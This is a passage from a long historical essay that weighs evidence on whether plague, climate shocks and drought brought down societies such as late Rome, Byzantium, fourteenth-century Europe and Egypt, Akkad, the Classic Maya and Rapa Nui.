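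The empire nevertheless survived. It broke into three parts for a time, but the emperor Aurelian had reunited them by 274. Its currency was debased and it had a new military elite, but it still governed the western provinces for more than another century. Harper himself says that the Plague of Cyprian did not cause Rome's fall. If he is right about the drought and the deaths, the empire's survival is an impressive case of a state withstanding several shocks at once.

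But both are uncertain. Harper's estimate that Alexandria lost 62% of its people comes from the number receiving public grain, which would also fall if people fled. A 2019 review of his book, also titled *The Fate of Rome*, objects that scholars dispute the dates of two key letters by the city's bishop. Harper chose a date that places the outbreak during a severe drought, but the reviewer considers it the weakest of those proposed.

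Harper treats nature as only a secondary cause of the west's final collapse. He suggests that a drought on the Tibetan Plateau in the mid-fourth century drove the Huns westward, and that they pushed the Goths into the empire. This requires the Huns to have been the same people as the Xiongnu, nomads known from Chinese records. The review of *The Fate of Rome* points out that there is little archaeological evidence for this, and that the Huns may have been a thousand miles or more west of the drought.

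### The reply from Haldon and colleagues

Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018) answered Harper's book with a three-part review, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*. They agree that historians should take the environment seriously, but they argue that Harper chose and interpreted his evidence to fit his conclusion, both on climate and on how disease affected the Roman state.

Haldon and colleagues say, for example, that Harper overlooked a major controversy about the Antonine Plague. Published estimates of its death toll range from 1% to 25% of the empire's population, or from 750,000 to almost 19 million people if the population was 75 million. Historians whose arguments depend on the higher figure can't treat it as established.

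Critics have similar doubts about the cooling after 536, which researchers often call the Late Antique Little Ice Age. According to the review of *The Fate of Rome*, summers were cooler until about 660, but Harper sometimes describes a year-round freeze lasting two and a half centuries. Parts of Europe seem to have had warm winters at the time, and climate records from antiquity are too few to support claims about the whole world.

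The weather may even have been good for farmers in much of the eastern empire. Haldon, Mordechai and colleagues report in *History meets palaeoscience* (2018) that winter rain and snow in the eastern Mediterranean increased between about 300 and 600 and were heaviest in the sixth century. Villages spread into land that had normally been too dry for regular farming. A cold summer could still ruin a harvest, but the wetter winters and the spread of villages are hard to reconcile with a general agricultural collapse after 536.

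The reviewer also objects that only Rome appears to suffer in Harper's account. If pandemics and cooling affected much of Eurasia, Harper needs to explain why they were so much worse for Rome than for its neighbours. Unless we compare Rome with other societies, we cannot separate the effects of the shocks from those of Rome's own condition.

Harper responded in the same issue with *Integrating the natural sciences and Roman history* (2018). His other writing gives him a reasonable defence against the charge of determinism. In his 2016 essay he asks historians to study how environmental trouble "sometimes did–and sometimes did not" overwhelm a society, and in his magazine article he denies that the end of the good climate doomed Rome in any simple way. These general disclaimers cannot resolve the objections about particular dates and death tolls.

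*Fates of Romes* (2020), another review, treats the book as a turning point after which ancient historians can no longer ignore climate and disease, but warns against accepting its determinism uncritically. Eisenberg (2021), in *Naturalists, Catastrophic Pandemics, and the End of Rome*, adds that scholars have always explained Rome's fall through the concerns of their own time. Harper says much the same about his own generation. This habit is a reason to check environmental explanations carefully, although a fashionable explanation can still be correct.

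### How many people did the Justinianic Plague kill?

The highest estimates would make the plague one of the worst disasters in history. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* describes a "maximalist" view in which it killed between a quarter and a half of the eastern empire's people, or 15 to 100 million, within a few years. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a lower estimate of 20%, or about 5.6 million deaths, for 541 to 544, and 33% to 50% for the whole period to 600.

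These figures are hard to reconcile. If 5.6 million people were 20% of the population, the empire had 28 million inhabitants, and even if half of them died, the toll would be only 14 million. The larger totals require either a much bigger population or many deaths outside the empire. The 20% estimate is also weak because it applies a death rate estimated for Constantinople to the whole empire. Plague could have been much worse in a crowded port that imported grain, and rats along with it, than in a mountain village.

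In 2019 a team of historians and scientists argued that the plague's effects on population were "inconsequential". Mordechai (2020), a member of the team, describes two tests in *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?*. The team first collected the texts that mention any of the plague's eighteen outbreaks, counted the words each author wrote about the plague and recorded whether he described symptoms. Most of these authors wrote very little about it, and most surviving texts from the period do not mention it at all.

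The researchers then looked for a change around 541 in other kinds of evidence, preferring items they could date to a single year. They found no change in trend in any of them:

| Evidence | What the team found | Why many deaths might not show |
|---|---|---|
| Inscriptions | Similar numbers before and after 541 | Rich survivors could still pay for them |
| Papyri from Egypt | Similar numbers | Deaths also create paperwork, such as wills |
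| Coins | Similar quantities in circulation | Coins outlive their owners |
| Laws | No break at the plague's arrival | A crisis can produce more laws |
| Graves with several bodies | Already increasing well before 541 | Survivors may have buried victims singly |
| Cereal pollen in lake mud | No change | Survivors may have kept the best fields in use |

These results are much stronger evidence against the highest death tolls than against moderate ones. Suppose that 100 datable papyri survive from the ten years before the plague and that the number written depends on population. If half the people died, we would expect about 50 from the next ten years, a drop that chance alone would almost never produce. If a fifth died, we would expect about 80, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about 8% of the time. Several independent kinds of evidence should together reveal a smaller loss,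 but only if they all rise and fall with population. The Black Death shows that continuity in public life does not prove that few people died.

Peter Sarris, a Cambridge historian, replied in 2021 in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'*. The University of Cambridge reports that he objects particularly to counting the words ancient writers devoted to the plague. The historian Procopius interrupted a long military narrative to describe the plague in Constantinople, and Sarris thinks the interruption is more significant than the length of the passage. Authors wrote about the subjects their kind of book required, so the lack of any mention of plague in a work of theology is weak evidence that its author saw none.

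Sarris also reads the laws differently. In March 542 Justinian issued measures to support the banks and wrote that death had "spread to every region". In 544 he tried to cap wages, complaining that the plague had made workers greedy when it should have made them better people. Employers would have had little need for such a law unless workers had become scarce. Justinian issued many laws from 542 to 545, then far fewer for the rest of his reign.

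The government also issued lightweight gold coins, the first such reduction since it introduced that currency in the fourth century, and cut the weight of its copper coins. Sarris concludes that the plague worsened an existing shortage of money. We cannot tell from the coins alone how much the plague contributed, because Justinian was already paying for a war in Italy, and the Persians had sacked the rich Syrian city of Antioch in 540. The fall in lawmaking after 545 is also ambiguous evidence, since Justinian had completed his greatest legal reforms before the plague arrived. The wage law is harder to explain without many deaths, at least in and around the capital.

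In another article, *Plague, paleogenetics, and the boundaries of the discipline of history*, the sceptics argue that Justinian's building, religious policies and military campaigns all continued despite the plague. Sarris would accept much of this, but he argues that a state can survive a terrible epidemic, so its survival does not show that the epidemic was mild. The same reasoning applies to every state that survived a compound catastrophe, so we need evidence of a shock's severity other than whether the state fell.

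The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Mordechai accepts that some cities had major outbreaks while many others did not. If a third of the empire's people lived in places where plague killed 40%, about 13% of the whole population would have died, or 3.7 million out of 28 million. That would be a catastrophe for those cities but could leave little trace in a count of inscriptions. Although the evidence does not give us a reliable number, it fits a toll of this kind better than either the death of half the empire or an epidemic with no wider consequences.

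### What ancient DNA adds

Plague kills too quickly to leave marks on bones, but DNA from the bacterium that causes it, *Yersinia pestis*, can survive in the pulp inside teeth, which has a rich blood supply during life. If researchers find this DNA in a tooth, they can be fairly sure the person was infected when they died. Such DNA evidence ended a long argument about whether the Justinianic Plague was bubonic plague.

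DNA also shows that plague reached places no chronicler mentioned. Researchers have found it in early medieval graves in Germany, France, Spain and England. At Edix Hill, a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire, many of the dead carried it, and their strain belongs to the earliest known branch of the pandemic. Sarris suggests that plague may have reached England before 541, perhaps through the Baltic and Scandinavia. If so, 541 is the wrong dividing line for a before-and-after test in northern Europe.

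For years, most genetic evidence of the plague came from outside the empire. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic*, a 2025 study, helped fill this gap with plague DNA from people buried beneath the Roman hippodrome at Jerash, in Jordan. The DNA confirms that plague killed people in the eastern Mediterranean, where most of the written accounts come from.

None of this shows what share of the population died. In *Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification*, researchers sampled 79 people from 46 burials in Bavaria and Austria. They looked for graves containing two or more bodies because these seemed more likely to hold plague victims. That is a sensible way to find the bacterium, but it means the share of positive results can't be used to estimate the share of villagers killed. Negative results are also hard to interpret because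 DNA often decays completely.

To estimate deaths from a cemetery, researchers would need to sample it without favouring suspected plague graves, know how often the test misses an infection, and know how many people lived nearby. They would also need to date the graves closely enough to separate one outbreak from the next, but radiocarbon dates usually span decades. Even then, they would have a death rate for only one community. Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) quotes Hendrik Poinar, a geneticist on the sceptics' team, as saying that the presence of the germ "does not in itself mean catastrophe".

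### How the eastern empire shrank and survived

The empire was still gaining territory after the plague arrived. Justinian's armies completed their conquest of Italy in 554 and took part of southern Spain. But Italy suffered war, famine and plague within two decades, and historians can't say exactly how much each contributed to its later poverty. In 568 the Lombards invaded and soon took much of the peninsula.

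The larger losses came after 602, when soldiers on the Danube mutinied, killed the emperor Maurice and put an officer named Phocas on the throne. The Persian king Khosrow II used the murder as a reason for war. His armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and in 626 they threatened Constantinople together with the Avars, a people from north of the Danube. The emperor Heraclius won the war in 628 and recovered the lost provinces. Arab armies invaded Syria only six years later. They won a decisive battle at the river Yarmouk in 636, and by 642 they had taken most of Egypt.

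We can try to trace this disaster back to the plague. Fewer taxpayers would have meant less money for soldiers, and Maurice had already provoked one mutiny in 588 by trying to cut their pay. A later mutiny led to the Persian war, which left the empire exhausted when the Arabs attacked. The later links in this chain are well recorded. The first link, from plague to a shortage of money, is the weakest, because Justinian's wars and buildings had also been expensive and because sixty years separate the first outbreak from Maurice's death. Later waves of plague could have kept the population low, but how many people they killed is still unresolved.

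The evidence that the Persian and Arab wars interacted is much better. The Arabs invaded before the Roman state had recovered from the war with Persia. Its officials and troops had only just returned to Syria and Egypt after a long Persian occupation.

Persia had fought the same long war as the Roman Empire and faced the same Arab armies. Plague struck it too, probably killing its king in 628. Yet the Arabs had destroyed the Persian state by 651, while the Roman Empire survived. Plague does not explain the difference, and it also killed many Arab soldiers in Syria in 638 and 639. Geography and politics seem more important. Persia had gone through a series of rulers in four years of civil strife, and its capital stood in the exposed lowlands of Iraq. Constantinople had enormous walls and a fleet, and the Taurus mountains made it hard for Arab armies to hold land in Anatolia.

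Grain from Sicily helped too. After the empire lost Egypt, the island supplied much of the grain for Constantinople and the imperial armies. In *History meets palaeoscience*, Haldon and colleagues argue that this made the empire dependent on Sicily just as the island's climate was becoming drier. Pollen shows that large-scale grain farming declined there, and Sicily lost its importance in the eighth century. The victorious Umayyad caliphs, who ruled from Damascus, also relied on grain from a region that was drying out, the inland Levant. The Abbasids overthrew them in 750 and moved the capital to Iraq, where rivers watered the fields. Drought was hardly the only reason for Sicily's decline or the shift of power to Iraq, but these cases show that climate could weaken both sides in these wars.

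The eastern Roman, or Byzantine, Empire suffered a long setback in the seventh century. Its cities shrank, everyday trade used far fewer coins, and it lost Egypt permanently. But emperors continued to tax, legislate and command armies from the same capital, which is why Tainter does not count the empire as a collapse. By 1025 it was again the strongest power in the region, with frontiers on the Danube and in northern Syria. The provinces it had lost did not collapse either. Egyptians and Syrians kept paying taxes, at first often to the same local officials, who now passed the money to a caliph.

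## Why did the disasters of the fourteenth century not end European states?

The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's people but left their fields, buildings, money and rules of inheritance in place. Survivors could take over farms and offices, and kings could go on taxing them. Plague also struck rival kingdoms at about the same time, so none gained much of an advantage over its neighbours. Nearly every European state survived, even though parts of the continent had already suffered famine, cattle disease and war. The population took generations to recover, but many English survivors were better paid than their grandparents, while Egypt's peasants became poorer after the same plague.

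### Famine, cattle disease, war and plague

Very cold winters and wet summers ruined harvests across northern Europe from 1315 to 1317. Antoine and Hillson report in *Famine, the Black Death, and health in fourteenth-century London* that even modestly wealthy Londoners could not afford enough food, and that hungry people came to the city for help and died in its streets. The population of Essex villages fell by about 15%, although this includes people who moved to London. Then a disease killed most of England's cattle, and dairy products remained scarce into the 1330s. The Hundred Years' War between England and France began in 1337, and plague reached England in 1348.

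*Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* (Godde, DeWitte and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of the losses in England, and *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* gives the figure for Europe.

| Disaster | Dates | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Great Famine | 1315–1317 | 10–15% of people in England |
| Cattle disease | 1319–1320 | Over 60% of cattle in England and Wales |
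| Black Death | 1347–1351 | 30–50% of Europeans, 30–60% in affected parts of England |
| Second plague | 1361 | 10–30% in affected parts of England |

A community that suffered both plagues would have lost 37% of its people on the lowest estimates and 72% on the highest, if births between the plagues are ignored.

The economic historian Bruce Campbell argues that these disasters were part of a single great change. His lectures, *The Great Transition* (Campbell, 2013), describe a society that flourished in a favourable climate and became more vulnerable as the climate grew less stable. Plague then pushed it into a new equilibrium. *The Great Transition* (Green, 2018), a review of Campbell's later book, explains that Campbell dates the change from the 1260s to the 1470s and sees it as one-way, not part of a cycle.

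Climate, disease and society certainly all changed in those two centuries, but it is much harder to show that the changing climate started the plague. *The Chinggisid Crisis of the mid-fourteenth century* (Biran and Landa, 2024) reviews the evidence from Asia, where the plague originated. The bacterium split into several new lineages before the Black Death, but one genetic estimate puts the split anywhere between 1142 and 1339. Some historians, including Monica Green, think Mongol armies were already spreading plague in the first half of the thirteenth century, before Campbell's transition began. The climate also varied widely within Central Asia. Tree rings show that one mountain range became wetter in the fourteenth century, while those from another less than 1,000 km away show no significant change.

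The earlier disasters did not lead directly to the plague either. Cold and hunger may have weakened the cattle, but the infection still had to reach them. The war grew out of disputes over the French throne and English lands in France. Godde and colleagues report that English harvests were fairly stable and rural wages improved between 1321 and 1347, so the famine had been over for a generation when the plague arrived.

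### Did famine relief bring the plague?

In December 2025 the historian Martin Bauch and the geographer Ulf Büntgen proposed a much more direct link between bad weather and plague. University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* describes their argument, which has four steps:

1. One or more eruptions around 1345 cooled southern Europe.
2. The cold, wet weather ruined harvests.
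3. Venice, Genoa and Pisa bought grain in 1347 from the Golden Horde, the Mongol state north of the Black Sea.
4. The grain ships also carried fleas infected with plague.

Good evidence supports the first step. In 1345, 1346 and 1347, trees in the Spanish Pyrenees formed "blue rings", whose cell walls had not hardened properly in the cold. Three such summers in a row are very unusual. Writers of the time also mentioned cloudy skies and dark lunar eclipses, which volcanic haze can cause. Scientific American's *How an Overlooked Eruption May Have Sparked the Black Death* reports that volcanic debris in ice from both poles points to an eruption near the equator. However, nobody has identified the volcano, and an eruption late in 1345 could not explain that year's cold summer.

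The second step is also plausible. Records describe a serious crop failure in north-western Italy in late 1345, after heavy rainstorms. But rain can ruin a harvest without an eruption, so the evidence for the crop failure is stronger than the evidence that an eruption caused it.

Hunger gave the Italians a reason to look for grain, but it may not explain why they bought it from the Golden Horde in 1347. A conflict with the Horde had disrupted their Black Sea trade from 1343 until peace returned in 1347. Italian ships might have gone back to the Black Sea that year even after good harvests, though they would probably have brought home less grain.

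The last step is the least certain. The University of Cambridge says only that the ships "most likely" carried infected fleas. Bauch points to Milan and Rome, which probably escaped the Black Death and apparently did not need to import grain after 1345. But they may have escaped for other reasons, since both cities lie inland and Milan's rulers are said to have walled up infected households. Other kinds of trade could evidently carry the disease too, because plague reached Alexandria in 1347 even though Egypt grew plenty of grain and bought slaves, not wheat, from the Black Sea region.

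Even if each of the four steps were 85% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be only about 52% likely. Henry Fell, a plague ecologist who did not work on the study, told Scientific American that the hypothesis was "refreshingly tight" but that the links between climate and plague are hard to disentangle.

If the hypothesis is right, the grain imports that saved Italians from famine also exposed them to the plague, a much worse disaster. The eruption did not create the plague, which seems to have been killing people in what is now Kyrgyzstan by 1338. Busy trade routes already connected the Black Sea with Italy, so the disease would probably have arrived within a few years anyway. The grain ships may explain why it came in 1347, but they explain much less about why it killed so many people.

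### Did childhood hunger make plague deadlier?

The famine could also have made the Black Death worse by weakening the children who survived it. *Between Famine and Death* (DeWitte and Slavin, 2013) instead proposes that the famine killed the frailest people and left a relatively healthy population. It suggests that the cattle disease then deprived the next generation of protein, calcium and vitamin B12, which made it more vulnerable to plague.

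Skeletal evidence supports the general idea that poor health increased the risk of dying of plague. *Selectivity of Black Death mortality with respect to preexisting health* (DeWitte and Wood, 2008) compares plague victims from London's East Smithfield cemetery with people buried in ordinary cemeteries in two Danish towns. It concludes that the Black Death killed frail people more often than healthy ones, though the difference was probably smaller than in normal times. But skeletal signs of frailty can have many causes besides hunger.

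*Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England* (DeWitte, Beaumont and colleagues, 2025) looked for direct evidence of hunger in the teeth of 275 people. A starving body breaks down its own muscle and fat, which raises the proportion of heavy nitrogen in growing tissue while heavy carbon stays level or falls. Dentine, the tissue beneath the enamel, preserves this pattern because it does not renew itself.

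The group from around the time of the Black Death included 78 people, 69 of them from plague burials. Below the age of 30, those with signs of childhood hunger had a 39% lower risk of death at any given age than those without. Above 30, they had twice the risk, but this age group included only 23 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The lower risk among the young does not show that hunger protected them from plague. Everyone in the sample died, so the calculation compares the ages at which they died. Most died within about two years of one another, so a victim aged 35 had been a small child during the famine, while one aged five was born long after it. Signs of hunger appear in 13 of the 23 victims aged 30 or over, but in 14 of the 54 younger ones. Because the calculation counts everyone who reached 30 as a survivor up to that age, hunger would seem protective even if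 it had no effect.

The overall figures also show no sign of a large harmful effect. About 35% of the Black Death group had signs of childhood hunger, compared with 45% of people buried later and 61% of those buried between 1200 and 1250. If hunger had made plague much deadlier, we might expect these signs to be more common among the victims. But the groups grew up in different decades, so this is only weak evidence.

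Godde and colleagues studied the second plague using 5,405 adult skeletons from London. Of the 105 plague victims, 78% had lines in their tooth enamel where growth had stopped in childhood, compared with 50% of people who died of causes other than plague or famine. The difference is large, but illness can cause the same lines, and an algorithm filled in many missing measurements. Some results also changed with the method; for example, plague victims were more likely to be women in one analysis and men in another.

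To test the effect of the famine properly, researchers would need to compare plague victims with people born in the same years who survived the epidemic. As a useful first step, Antoine and Hillson planned to match daily growth lines in the teeth of 30 victims aged 30 to 40 with London's wheat prices during the famine. This could identify victims who had gone hungry, but it would not show how many equally hungry people survived the plague. Childhood hunger may well have made plague deadlier, but the skeletal evidence does not yet show that it did.

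### How the kingdoms kept going

Plague took no territory, unlike the invaders of the western Roman Empire. A king who lost 40% of his subjects had fewer people to tax, but each survivor had more land and could, in principle, pay more. The disease also passed through most towns within months, so a government could start to recover before the next outbreak.

England and France agreed a truce in 1347 and renewed it during the epidemic, but by 1355 they were fighting again. The English captured the French king in 1356, and peasants north of Paris rebelled two years later. Yet the French state survived, and the new taxes it raised to pay the king's ransom gave later kings a more regular income. Both governments still had the capacity to fight an expensive war within a decade of losing a large share of their people.

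South-eastern Europe fared worse. Serbia's empire broke up after its ruler, Stefan Dušan, died in 1355, mainly because regional lords would not obey his son. The Byzantine Empire had just come through a civil war when plague reached Constantinople in 1347. In 1354 an earthquake wrecked the walls of Gallipoli, and Ottoman troops occupied the town. The Byzantines were too weak to drive them out, but their state lasted for another 99 years.

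### England and Egypt after the plague

England and Egypt had farm economies of roughly equal size before the plague, according to Borsch, in *The Black Death in Egypt and England*. Both then lost a large part of their workforce. Three historians had argued in 1970 that cold, war and plague led to a long depression in both countries. Borsch (2004), in *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch*, replied that their economies had actually moved in opposite directions:

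| | England | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Rose | Seem to have fallen by the mid-fifteenth century |
| Rents | Fell | Landlords refused to reduce them |
| Grain prices | Fell | Rose |
| Cloth | Cheaper and more plentiful | Scarcer and more expensive |
| Farming by the early 1500s | Value of output back to its earlier level | Revenue down from about 9 million dinars to little more than 1 million |

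English landlords resisted giving up their advantages. Parliament capped wages in 1351, as Justinian had tried to do in 544. But a landlord with empty fields could gain by offering his neighbour's workers a better deal, and over time the landlords failed to act together. They turned some of the spare land into sheep pasture, which made wool cheaper just as better-paid workers could afford more cloth.

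Egypt's landlords were mostly officers of the Mamluks, the military elite that ruled the country. Their estates were scattered, often changed hands, and could not be passed on to their children, while officials in the cities managed the peasants. An officer therefore had less reason to compete for workers on any one estate, and Borsch argues that this helped the landlords act together to keep rents high. Many peasants fled to the cities, so the landlords eventually lost out too.

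Egypt also depended on an irrigation system that needed a huge amount of labor every year. *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch, 2014) describes how canals carried the autumn Nile flood into large basins, where dikes held the water until it had soaked the soil. Each spring, workers had to clear silt from the canals and repair the dikes, some of which were 20 km long. Fifteenth-century writers put the workforce for the main regional system at 120,000, and Borsch finds similar numbers in nineteenth-century records.

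That work did not shrink with the population. If 40% of the workers died, each survivor would have to do two-thirds more to keep the whole system running. An English farmer could abandon his worst field without harming his neighbours, but a blocked canal could deprive several villages of water. The lost harvests would then leave less money for repairs and drive more peasants away. This destabilising feedback explains how the same disease could do much more lasting economic damage in Egypt than in England.

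Plague also kept returning. Borsch cites a count of 28 outbreaks in Egypt between 1349 and 1517, or about one every six years. The outbreak of 1430 killed roughly 90,000 people in Cairo alone. Estimates of Egypt's losses range from a third of the population to more than 40% of rural people. *Bring Out Your Dead*, pmjuul's review of a recent history of the Black Death, gives a figure of 80%, but only for the city of Cairo.

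Borsch's comparison makes a good case that institutions and geography affected the outcome, but two countries are too few to show which mattered more. His book emphasises landholding, while his 2014 article emphasises irrigation, and Egypt differed from England in both. Egypt's harvests may also have fallen less than its revenue, which collapsed partly because the government sold land and charitable foundations took over many estates.

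### States that lasted and states that fell

Even this economic disaster did not quickly destroy the Mamluk state, which lasted until the Ottoman conquest of 1517. The earlier collapse described in the policy brief by Hoyer and colleagues might refer to 1382, when one line of sultans lost the throne, but that was only a change of regime.

The Mongol states fared much worse. By the early fourteenth century the Mongol Empire had split into four states, and the one in Iran collapsed in the mid-1330s, before the Black Death reached the Middle East. The Yuan dynasty lost China in 1368, after decades of floods, droughts, locusts and famine. Biran and Landa report that it had spent 20% to 30% of its budget on relief. The dynasty survived the worst of the natural disasters, but relief spending emptied its treasury and contributed to severe inflation. By the 1350s, relief sent as paper money could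 lose its value before it arrived.

Biran and Landa nevertheless think the main problem was political. Mongol rulers relied on the loyalty of nomadic nobles, which was harder to keep once the conquests stopped. Natural disasters then made it harder still. The collapse in Iran supports their argument because the Black Death cannot have caused it. The Yuan dynasty is a better example of disasters and political weakness making each other worse.

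### The long recovery

In most of Europe, the disasters caused a long setback. England had perhaps five million people in 1300 and about half as many in the 1520s, and its population did not return to the 1300 level until the seventeenth century.

The survivors' lives improved much sooner. The anthropologist Sharon DeWitte compared 464 London skeletons from before the plague with 133 from after it, and Scientific American reports that people lived longer in the later period. Higher wages and better food could explain the change, but the deaths of so many frail people could also have raised the average lifespan, even if nobody's health had improved.

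## Has any society collapsed from a single cause?

A few small societies have, but the famous examples are much less clear. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe's people, yet nearly all its states survived, so a shock must be extraordinarily severe to end a large society by itself. Writers have nevertheless blamed drought for the fall of the Akkadian Empire and the Classic Maya cities, deforestation for a supposed crash on Rapa Nui (Easter Island), and Spanish invasion for the end of the Aztec and Inca empires.

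A sufficient cause of collapse is one that would have ended a society even if nothing else had been wrong. Showing that a society would have survived without a drought does not prove that the drought was sufficient, because the society might also have survived the drought if it had not been fighting a civil war.

### Akkad and the drought of 2200 BC

The Akkadian Empire joined the irrigated cities of southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, to rain-fed farmland further north. It broke up in about 2150 BC. In 1993 the archaeologist Harvey Weiss and his colleagues blamed a sudden drought, based mainly on their findings at Tell Leilan in north-eastern Syria. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that 10,000 to 20,000 people had lived there until they left in about 2200 BC, and that the site then stayed empty for 300 years. Soil from the site contained fewer earthworm holes and more windblown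 dust, which suggests dry conditions. India Environment Portal's *An empire withers away* describes the rest of the argument, in which northerners lost their wheat, barley and sheep, and so many moved south that food and water ran short there too.

Drought is a good explanation for the abandonment of Tell Leilan. An army can empty a city, but fertile land does not usually stay empty for three centuries unless something is wrong with it. Other researchers later linked the same drought to the decline of societies around the world.

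The worldwide drought now looks doubtful. *The 4.2 ka event is not remarkable* (McKay, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) searched 1,142 climate datasets for sudden changes over the past 12,000 years. Around 2200 BC, about 7% of rainfall and moisture records showed a significant change, compared with an average of 12% across all periods. There was little sign of drought in the Middle East at that date and much more about 200 years later. *The timing, duration and magnitude of the 8.2 ka event*, a study of 275 cave records from around the world, also did not detect an abrupt change around 2200 BC.

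McKay and colleagues think the event became famous partly because researchers concentrated on places where they had already found it. *Low variability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation throughout the Holocene* offers some tentative counterevidence. It reports that a major system of Atlantic currents may have weakened by about 15% between 4,500 and 3,800 years ago, but we can infer very little from that about rainfall in Syria in any particular decade.

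A severe local drought could still have struck the area around Tell Leilan. McKay and colleagues looked for changes lasting centuries and accepted records with only about one measurement per century, so they could easily have missed a drought that lasted thirty years.

Archaeological evidence from the wider region makes drought seem a less complete explanation. *Collapse and continuity* (Lawrence, Palmisano and de Gruchy, 2021) uses 963 radiocarbon dates and surveys of 1,157 sites to estimate population changes across the northern Fertile Crescent, from Iraq to the Mediterranean. The population grew rapidly from about 2750 BC, levelled off two centuries later and began to fall around 2250 BC. By then farmers had spread into land where crops often failed, and the paper suggests that the boom might have ended even without a drought.

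The paper's evidence that the population had outgrown its food supply is fairly weak, because it is mainly that the population rose above a growth curve fitted to the same radiocarbon dates. The paper's comparison of wetter and drier areas is more useful. A drought should have done the most damage where less than 300 mm of rain fell each year. Population did fall more steeply there, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

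Politics could also have ended the empire. The Sumerian King List describes a struggle for the Akkadian throne with the words "Who was king? Who was not king?", and the Gutians, a people from the mountains, invaded. A new state, the Third Dynasty of Ur, then ruled the south from about 2112 to 2004 BC, in the middle of the supposed 300-year drought. Drought may have been enough to empty Tell Leilan but not to bring down the empire that governed it.

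### Drought and the Classic Maya

The Maya are a better test because the rainfall records are far more precise. Between about 800 and 1000, people abandoned most of the great cities in the southern lowlands of the Yucatán Peninsula, and Maya rulers stopped putting up dated stone monuments.

*Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the wet season was unusually dry for at least three years in a row. One lasted 13 years, longer than any drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900. The evidence comes from a stalagmite that grew by about a millimetre a year. Rainwater contains a higher proportion of heavy oxygen in dry years, and the stalagmite preserves the difference. Taking around a dozen samples from each yearly layer made it possible to measure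 each wet season separately.

Such droughts could have been devastating, because maize, beans and squash all do badly if even one wet season fails. Famines after colonial-era droughts reduced the Maya population by an estimated 20% to 50%, although yellow fever also struck Yucatán during the worst of them, in 1648.

James and colleagues compared the droughts with events at two cities within 100 km of the cave. The first, Uxmal, was the capital of the Puuc hills, where people had no rivers or natural wells and stored rain in cisterns.

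| Years AD | Rainfall near the cave | Nearby cities |
|---|---|---|
| 893–897 | Drought | Uxmal's earliest dated inscription, 895 |
| 899–905 | Drought | Uxmal's last dated inscription, 907 |
| 912–916 | Drought | Last dated inscription in the Puuc hills, about 910 |
| 929–942 | Drought | End of Uxmal's political system, about 950 |
| 942–1021 | Three shorter droughts and four wet spells | Chichén Itzá prospers until the late 900s |
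| 1021 to about 1070 | Stalagmite stops growing, perhaps because of drought | Chichén Itzá declines, about 1025–1050 |

The match is weak evidence because the droughts were so close together that almost any date would have matched one. The whole sequence could be up to six years too early or too late, so every year from 887 to 948 could have fallen in a drought. Uxmal's first dated inscription also comes from a drought, so the dates would support a theory that drought encouraged monument building about as well as a theory that drought ended it. The 13-year drought is more persuasive, because cisterns can supply a city through a dry year or two but hardly through thirteen.

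Hoyer and colleagues say that several Mesoamerican cities prospered in the drought conditions that contributed to the Maya collapse. Chichén Itzá is a popular example of a city that thrived while others fell, but its older part declined during the droughts around 900, and the city did best after 942, when droughts were shorter and further apart. It also collected tribute from much of northern Yucatán and may have imported maize. Its success shows that a city with distant sources of food could recover between droughts, but it is weaker evidence that any city could thrive during the worst ones.

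The stronger objection comes from the south, which is much wetter than the north-west but lost its cities first. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* uses a cave record from Belize to argue that political breakdown began there between 700 and 800, when severe drought coincided with less predictable rain. Farmers need predictable rain to decide when to plant. However, Haldon and colleagues point out that records from the central Maya area show little or no change in rainfall in the ninth and tenth centuries, when many of its cities emptied.

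They also describe Caracol, in Belize, which had about 100,000 people in 650. Its inhabitants had spent six centuries building terraces and reservoirs, and the city seems to have grown at the height of each dry period. Later, its ruling families abandoned policies that had kept the gap between rich and poor fairly small. After fighting in about 895, people suddenly left the centre, although the city was still prosperous. The earliest dated inscription at Uxmal, more than 400 km to the north, is from the same year.

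Drought probably helped end Uxmal and may have made wars elsewhere more likely or more damaging. But it does not explain why Caracol survived earlier dry periods and then fell. A single drought is an even worse explanation for the whole Maya collapse, which took two centuries and affected different cities at different times.

### The missing crash on Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui was once considered the clearest case of a society destroying itself. Polynesian settlers reached the small island, 3,700 km from South America, by about 1250. According to the "ecocide" theory, they grew to around 15,000 people, cut down all the trees and ran out of food. In this account, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s, and the islanders stopped carving their giant statues. Eighteenth-century European visitors estimated the population at only 1,500 to 3,000, which would be a fall of 80% to 90% from the theory's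 peak.

The trees did disappear, and the island's isolation makes outside causes before 1722 unlikely. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* also finds population declines lasting several generations, which it links to climate and the loss of palm trees. It estimates population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. Using similar evidence, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* concludes that the apparent declines are small enough to come from sampling error and radiocarbon calibration. There are too few dates to settle the disagreement.

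DNA provides a more independent test. When a population crashes, the survivors' descendants share more recent ancestors, and certain genetic variants appear together more often than in a larger population. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris. The population seems to have been smallest around the time of first settlement and to have grown steadily afterwards.

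The researchers then simulated the DNA that different population histories would have produced. Histories in which the population fell by half or more in the 1600s did not fit the actual DNA. This is strong evidence against the crash that the ecocide theory proposes, though a loss of a fifth or a quarter would be much harder to rule out.

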